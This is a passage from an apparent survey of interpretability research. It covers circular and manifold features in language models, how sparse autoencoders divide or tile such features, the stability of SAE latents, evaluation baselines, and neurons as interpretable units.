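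In GPT-2, Engels and colleagues found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combination of the two scores. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. They found few other multidimensional features they could interpret, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

### Calendar arithmetic

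To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They then moved the activation at the word "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The plane they found with the SAE also worked, though slightly less well than one they fitted to the prompts.

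These interventions show that the models read the day from the circle, but not that they calculate by moving around it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from this question into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months produced "February". The answer had begun to form at the last token by layer 18, but the circle didn't appear there until layers 22–25. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circle supplies the starting month and a general addition mechanism does the calculation. Engels and colleagues' description of the circles as "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks is therefore too strong for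 this model.

### Seven days along one direction

A circle also makes it harder to say what a single latent means. Suppose that each day has a vector of length one and that the seven vectors are evenly spaced around a circle. For a day k days from Tuesday, the dot product with Tuesday's direction is cos(2πk/7):

| Day | Reading along Tuesday's direction |
|---|---|
| Tuesday | 1 |
| Monday, Wednesday | 0.62 |
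| Sunday, Thursday | −0.22 |
| Friday, Saturday | −0.90 |

A latent that reads along this direction and subtracts 0.7 before applying ReLU activates only on Tuesday. A second latent that subtracts 0.5 instead has an activation of 0.5 on Tuesday and 0.12 on Monday and Wednesday. Someone reading the activating texts would say that the first latent means "Tuesday" and the second means "early in the week", although both read along the same direction.

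As with the three overlapping directions in the second section, no threshold works if the strength of the feature varies. A Monday with strength 1.2 has a reading of 0.75 along Tuesday's direction, which is enough to activate the first latent. Using both coordinates solves this problem because the angle gives the day and the length gives the strength.

### Rays and continuity

Chris Olah replied to Engels and colleagues in Anthropic's July 2024 updates. Circles are compatible with Olah's two criteria for linearity (see the first section), because each point on the circle defines a ray with a fixed meaning. But if the circle is continuous, there are infinitely many rays, none more important than the others, and treating each as a feature would give an infinite list.

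Olah suggested that continuity could also help distinguish a true multidimensional feature from several one-dimensional features that occur together. If a model represented "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be evidence for a single continuous feature. In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues found that "very early" moved a day's activation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next.

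Later evidence is less favourable to continuity. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44–60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. When the model had to predict the hour of an event, moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but outside the circle.

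Prompts that expressed uncertainty about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", didn't fill the gaps between days either. Their activations mostly stayed near one day's ray and moved towards the centre as the uncertainty grew. Gupta and colleagues also moved activations around the circle in equal steps at layer 2. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days, as expected if the model treated the days as seven separate states. They note that low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign of such states, and that days are unusually likely to have them because they have seven separate names. By Olah's test, though, the weekday circle now looks more like seven one-dimensional features sharing a plane.

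### Circles from correlations

The statistics of text can explain why such features would form a circle. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage. Each word was a separate feature, and the task did not involve the calendar, but the directions for the twelve months still formed a circle. The network gave similar directions to words that often appear together, and in the training text January appears more often with December and February than with August.

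Overlap between directions is useful here, although earlier sections treated it as a source of error. If a passage contains "December", the overlap raises the network's estimate that it also contains "Christmas", and it often does. The circle of months depends on compression, since it disappeared when there were enough dimensions for the months' directions to become orthogonal.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove a related result for word embeddings. If how often two months appear together depends only on the time between them, training arranges the months' embeddings in a circle. The circle can remain even without any sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues explain this by a hidden variable that influences many words at once. This variable could be the time of year, since words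 such as "snow" and "beach" also carry information about it. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the theory to other symmetries and use it to explain why language models represent celestial objects on a sphere.

Correlations can't explain every such shape. Prieto and colleagues distinguish features that record whether something is present from features that encode a numerical value. They trained one network to work out the direction from one US city to another, and a second to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. No two cities or numbers were correlated in the training data, but the first network learned a map and the second learned circles. The first needed the cities' coordinates to calculate its answers, and the second needed the numbers' sines and cosines. Accuracy was still 93% and 94% when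 the researchers kept only the directions that encoded these values, but fell to 22% and 3% when they removed those directions.

The shape alone therefore doesn't show whether a model calculates with it. A circle that reflects which words occur together can look like one that is part of an algorithm, and it takes an intervention to tell them apart.

### Feature manifolds

A feature manifold is a curve or surface in activation space along which a meaning changes gradually. One of the clearest examples comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it must track how many characters the current line contains.

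When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each value of this count from 1 to 150, the averages followed a twisting curve that took six dimensions to describe well. A linear probe still predicts the count very well, with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), so an accurate probe isn't enough to show that a single direction represents the count. Replacing the activation's position in those six dimensions with the average for another count changed whether the model started a new line. Removing the six dimensions made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break.

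Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why one dimension isn't enough. First, if 150 character counts were placed along a single direction, either neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart or the largest would need very long vectors, which normalisation would shorten. A curve can keep the counts apart without long vectors. Second, the model has to compare the count with the line width. If each were a number along a single direction, an attention head could only multiply them. A count of 40 on a 50-character line would score 2,000 and a count of 50 on a 100-character line 5,000, although the first is much closer to the margin.

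With a curve, the head can use a rotation. In a simplified version where both quantities are angles on a circle, the head's score is

cos(θ_width − θ_count − φ),

where φ is the angle of the rotation. The score is highest when the count is a fixed distance below the width, whatever the width is. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that work this way. Several heads use different offsets, which together give a precise estimate of the space left on the line.

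### How SAEs divide a curve

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the curve through ten latents from a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that covers several layers. Each latent was active over a range of counts, such as 35–55 or 45–65, and two or three were active at a time. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call this tiling. In the alternative, which they call capture, a small, fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the curve, and all of them are active at every point on it.

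Tiling can take two forms. In shattering, each latent covers its own section of the curve, with little overlap. In dilution, many partly redundant latents overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole curve. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on concepts such as temperature, colour and years. All five needed many more latents to reconstruct a curve than the curve had dimensions, so they classify these SAEs as diluting the curves. When the concept was years, most of the SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit and others that carried information about the decade.

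Tiling makes activating inputs misleading in a way that better sampling can't fix. The texts that activate a last-digit latent might support the accurate description "years ending in 3", but nothing in them would suggest that the latent belongs to a group that represents time. Tiling also changes what the strength of an activation means. In the weekday example, the latent that subtracts 0.5 has a value of 0.12 on both Monday and Wednesday. This low value indicates a different day, not a weaker case of Tuesday, and only another latent can distinguish Monday from Wednesday.

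Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that tiling explains why steering with one latent often works poorly, since turning up a single latent pushes the activation off the curve. Steering would then require changing several latents together, but the right group is hard to find. In a test with three known curves and three latents for each, the cosine between decoder weights did not reveal the groups. Measures of which latents are active together did much better, even for latents on the same curve that were almost never active at once. Engels and colleagues had relied on decoder cosines, so their method may have missed many multidimensional features.

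### The opposite half of a direction

Curves are also harder for standard SAEs to represent because SAE latents can't be negative. Two latents can represent only points in the wedge between their decoder directions, so a circle centred on zero needs at least three. Even a straight line through zero needs two latents, one for each half.

Zhu and colleagues argue that this splits contrasts such as male and female, or positive and negative sentiment, into separate latents. Their alternative, AbsTopK, keeps the k latents with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs. If k is 2 and the encoder computes (3, −4, 1), an ordinary TopK SAE keeps 3 and 1, whereas AbsTopK keeps 3 and −4. In one of their examples, a single latent is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. The effect of clamping the code-error latent in Claude 3 Sonnet to a negative value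 had already suggested that the negative half of a direction can be meaningful.

They compared AbsTopK with two standard types of SAE, TopK and JumpReLU, on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK had a lower reconstruction error at most levels of sparsity. Across eight combinations of model and layer, it always scored highest on spurious correlation removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation, though Chanin has since advised against using the second benchmark. It scored highest in six of the eight on sparse probing, and was best or tied for best in seven on absorption.

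Zhu and colleagues also used the SAEs to make models refuse harmful requests. On layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK raised the score on the safety benchmark HarmBench from 17.0 to 81.3, compared with 78.2 for TopK and 80.6 for a difference of means. The score on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, fell from 77.3 to 75.9. In the other three cases, the difference of means scored slightly higher on safety, while AbsTopK scored as high or higher on general knowledge.

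Part of this advantage may come from size. An AbsTopK SAE with N latents is equivalent to a TopK SAE with 2N latents, arranged in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. Zhu and colleagues gave every SAE the same number of latents, so AbsTopK had twice as many one-sided directions to choose from. A TopK SAE with twice as many latents would be a fairer comparison.

The two halves of a direction also don't always form a meaningful contrast. In the toy model of superposition from the first section, the network placed unrelated features in opposite directions to save space, and an AbsTopK latent could combine such a pair. On a circle of months, a latent with January at one end would have July at the other, which might suggest a contrast between winter and summer. On the circle of days, the negative end of Tuesday's direction falls between Friday and Saturday, but this doesn't show that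 the model treats the weekend as the opposite of Tuesday.

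## Would another decomposition find the same directions?

Another sparse autoencoder trained on the same network would find some of the same directions, but usually not all of them. The result depends on the number of latents, the type of encoder and the random initialization. Researchers therefore have to ask how much a latent reflects the network and how much it reflects the autoencoder.

### Feature splitting

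Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on the same MLP layer. One SAE had a latent for base64 text. A larger SAE had three latents instead: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary ASCII text. This replacement of one latent by several is called feature splitting.

A toy calculation shows why one latent can split into three. Suppose each of the three kinds of base64 text has an activation vector of length 1, equal to 0.9 times a shared direction plus 0.44 times its own direction, with all four directions at right angles. A single latent along the shared direction leaves a squared error of 0.19 on every kind. Three latents, one along each vector, remove the error, and only one is active at a time.

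Four latents, one for the shared direction and three for the differences, would also remove it. But two would be active at once, with values of 0.9 and 0.44, so the L1 penalty would be 1.34 instead of 1. The SAE's loss is therefore lower with three latents, even if the network treats "base64" and "digit" as separate variables.

### Stitching SAEs together

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a large enough SAE would settle on a final list of directions. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

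Stitching tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by adding latents to it from a larger one. If the added latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, the reconstruction error tends to fall. If the smaller SAE already has an equivalent latent, the reconstruction contains the same information twice and the error tends to rise. Latents whose decoder weights had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller SAE were mostly new.

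In GPT-2 Small, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE had no close match in a smaller SAE with 768 latents. One of the 657 activated on "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's mean squared error was 3.29 on inputs that activated this latent and 2.70 on others, compared with 2.52 and 2.23 for the larger SAE. So the smaller SAE was missing information, and splitting alone can't explain the difference between the two SAEs.

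To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four to rebuild each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Many meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

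This is good evidence that large SAEs learn combinations, as in Lewis Smith's example of coloured shapes, but weaker evidence that the network itself builds "Einstein" from these parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Shared components can also come from words that occur together, as in the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained. In the meta-SAE, for example, the latent for the Android operating system included a meta-latent for Californian cities.

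Leask and colleagues studied two language models and didn't test very large SAEs, and they don't rule out that canonical units exist. They advise trying several SAE sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### Other seeds and other models

Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that even SAEs of the same size, trained on the same data, learn different features when they start from different random weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* offers a possible reason. In one of its experiments, an SAE for Gemma-2-2B reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, close to its final 0.86. (Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average activation.) At that point most decoder directions had hardly moved from their random starting positions, and after 10% of training many still had a cosine of about 0.8 with their starting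 directions.

A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of at most 0.6 along any direction perpendicular to it. If two latents in separate runs both moved that far towards the same feature, their cosine would be about 0.36, and a researcher comparing decoder weights might not recognise them as a pair. But the measurements cover only early training, and the directions may move further later.

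Bricken and colleagues found similar features in different models, which suggested to them that features "have some existence beyond individual models". A latent that recurs is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But two models trained on similar text will both receive Arabic script and DNA sequences, so similar latents could reflect the text as easily as anything the models learned to do with it.

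A test with known features suggests that latents for common features are more likely to recur. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time and some far more common than others. Three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common, yet every type explained about 71% of the variance. An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations well while missing most rare features, and two SAEs may miss different ones.

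When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which limits active latents across a whole batch of inputs instead of for each input, recovered three features. These extreme results depend on the setup. Matryoshka SAEs were among the types that recovered 7–9% of the features, but they matched the known features much better on the different measure used in *SynthSAEBench*.

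### What each encoder assumes

The type of encoder matters because each can detect only certain arrangements of concepts. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out what each type assumes about these arrangements. A ReLU latent activates on one side of a flat boundary. If three concepts lie at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, no such boundary separates the middle concept from both of the others, so no ReLU latent can activate for the middle concept alone. JumpReLU latents, which stay at zero below a learned threshold, have the same limitation.

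TopK keeps only the k largest latent activations for each input. According to Hindupur and colleagues, this works if each concept has its own range of angles, but a fixed k is a problem when concepts differ in dimension. In their tests on artificial clusters, TopK had high reconstruction errors on concepts with more than k dimensions.

They propose an encoder called SpaDE, which measures the distance from the activation x to a learned prototype w_i for each latent:

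z = Sparsemax(−λ‖x − w_i‖²).

Sparsemax turns the scores into non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Many of them are exactly zero, and λ controls how many are zero. With λ = 1 and prototypes at −1, 0 and 1, an activation at 0 gives (0, 1, 0), so the middle latent now detects only the middle concept. An activation at 0.5 gives (0, 0.5, 0.5).

SpaDE detected concepts more selectively on artificial data, on a small language model trained on formal languages and on an image model. But it makes its own assumptions. Its values add up to 1, so a latent can't simply double when a feature becomes twice as strong. This makes SpaDE a poor fit for features that obey Chris Olah's condition of intensity as scaling. A single ReLU neuron in the next layer also couldn't isolate the middle concept, so the network would need several neurons to use what SpaDE finds. Hindupur and colleagues consider it a success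 that SpaDE's latents tile curved concepts, but Bhalla and colleagues think tiling makes it harder to interpret latents one at a time. Hindupur and colleagues accept that there may be no best type for every purpose and recommend choosing one to suit the data.

### SAEs with random parts

If training finds the network's own features, trained SAEs should clearly beat SAEs with random directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. The first fixes the decoder directions at random values and trains the rest of the SAE. The second, called "soft-frozen", lets each decoder direction move but keeps its cosine with its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher. The third fixes the encoder weights at random values and trains only the thresholds and decoder weights.

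These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs, with the better of two random starting methods for each frozen version:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

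Guessing would score 0.50 on sparse probing. The editing test transfers latent values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan without changing the language it gives for Paris.

Probing and automated interpretability scores use only the latents' activations, which don't depend on the decoder weights once training is over. This makes the frozen decoder's probing score less surprising. A random encoder is the harder test for both scores, and with one, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

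The soft-frozen version isn't very random either, because each direction can still move far enough from its starting direction to have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature. When the required cosine with the starting direction was raised to 0.95, which lowers that 0.6 to 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68.

Across two models and several layers, fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. So SAEs do learn something in training, but standard scores barely reflect it. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing, so the test barely distinguished a trained SAE from one with a random encoder. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* presents its results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of SAEs themselves, and proposes requiring new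 types of SAE to beat these baselines.

### Separating real latents from spurious ones

With tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis, which made many comparisons without correcting for their number, found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the people's emotions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability needs the same correction neuroscience did, and that researchers should treat explanations as statistical estimates and test them against explicit alternatives.

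Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applies a method for limiting false discoveries. For each latent, it generates an artificial "knockoff" with the same pattern of correlations but no information about the label. A classifier then learns from the latents and the knockoffs together, and each latent gets the score

W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its knockoff|.

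An irrelevant latent is as likely to score below zero as above it. The number of latents scoring −t or less therefore gives an estimate of how many irrelevant ones score t or more. The method picks the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1,

so that on average no more than 10% of the selected latents should be false discoveries.

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active of 32,768 latents in an SAE for Pythia-70M, using film reviews labelled positive or negative. The method selected 129. Enkhbayar describes the other 75% as "noise or spurious correlations", but the test doesn't show this. A real latent for DNA sequences would fail a test about film reviews. A latent could also fail because the classifier weighs all the latents together and another one carries the same information.

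Under this method, some irrelevant latents are expected to have strongly negative scores, so such scores don't identify "misleading" latents either, although Enkhbayar suggests they do. The 10% guarantee is only approximate here because Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs as if latent values followed a bell curve, whereas SAE latents are usually zero on most inputs. Selection shows only that a latent predicts the label, not that the model uses it.

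### The return to neurons

Using a network's own neurons avoids several of these choices, because nobody has to train a second network or decide how many latents it should have. But in 2023, neurons looked hopeless as units of meaning. Cammarata, who worked on OpenAI's automated explanations that year, recalls that only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

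Cammarata's October 2026 essay gives very different figures for Qwen3-32B. In preliminary audits that count a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

On this account, many apparent mixtures arise because what a neuron detects expands during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Without that history, the final list of texts that activate the neuron looks arbitrary.

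Bricken and colleagues had given a reason to expect neurons that really do mix unrelated features. Suppose a network has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features each indicate a different next token. If the neuron detects only feature A, the network predicts A's token perfectly, but the other three tokens remain equally likely when the neuron is off, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron detects A or B, two tokens are always equally likely, and the loss is lower, at ln 2 ≈ 0.69, even if A and B are unrelated. Cammarata replied with evidence from image models across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, but did not combine unrelated ones.

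Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in these MLPs to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Another model, given written descriptions of the neurons, predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire, but it only had to tell activating text from random text, a test that is easy for SAE latents too. In a harder test, new text written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated meanings.

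The sparsity result looks less impressive in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each of 23 models needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Explaining one prediction could therefore involve more neurons as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to understand. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises the concern that results depend on the prompts researchers use, while interpretability is supposed to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

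### A neuron's inputs and outputs

Using neurons doesn't remove the gap between detecting and representing. In many current models, a neuron has two sets of input weights, g and u, and one set of output weights, w. It adds

SiLU(g · x)(u · x) w

to the residual stream. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, so g · x acts as a gate that is nearly shut when it is very negative. With the gate open, u · x can still be negative, and the neuron then adds a multiple of −w. Its two poles thus write in opposite directions.

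Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the output both when the model recalls the password cracker John the Ripper and when it recalls who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the neuron's activating texts doesn't mention John. From its inputs, the neuron looks like a mixture of hacking and the Bible, but its output is the same in both cases.

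Shone and Dunlap's finding that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once doesn't contradict the older evidence of mixed neurons, because it concerns what a neuron writes at a given moment, while the older studies looked at what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap read output weights with Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which measures how small changes to an activation affect later layers, averaged over many token positions. Unlike the logit lens, it accounts for the effects of later layers, but it requires running text through the model, and averaging can hide effects that differ between contexts.

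In a companion study, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by both their inputs and their outputs. The chosen neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered models about as well as trained methods did. This practical success didn't require treating a neuron's input and output sides as one thing.

### A useful decomposition or the network's own

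A decomposition can be useful even if the network doesn't compute with the units it finds. To show that it is useful, researchers need only compare it with the alternatives on a task such as steering or finding a hidden behaviour, and the best choice may differ from task to task. Claiming that the network computes with those particular units requires further evidence.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the directions a model computes with. As Bushnaq writes in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, the features in which a model computes "do not need to form a basis or dictionary for its activations". In the toy network from Makelov and colleagues, the activations are (x, 0, x), and only the third entry carries x to the output. For positive x, an SAE could reconstruct these activations perfectly with one latent along (1, 0, 1)/√2, and ablating that latent would have exactly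 the expected effect. But half of that direction's squared length lies along the first entry, which doesn't affect the output.

The case for neurons is stronger, because the network computes each neuron's value separately. But later layers read the residual stream, which holds only the sum of what earlier neurons and attention heads have written. The next layer receives the same vector whether one neuron adds 2 units of a direction or four neurons add half a unit each. The network can therefore use a direction that no single neuron writes, and finding it requires analyzing more than individual neurons.
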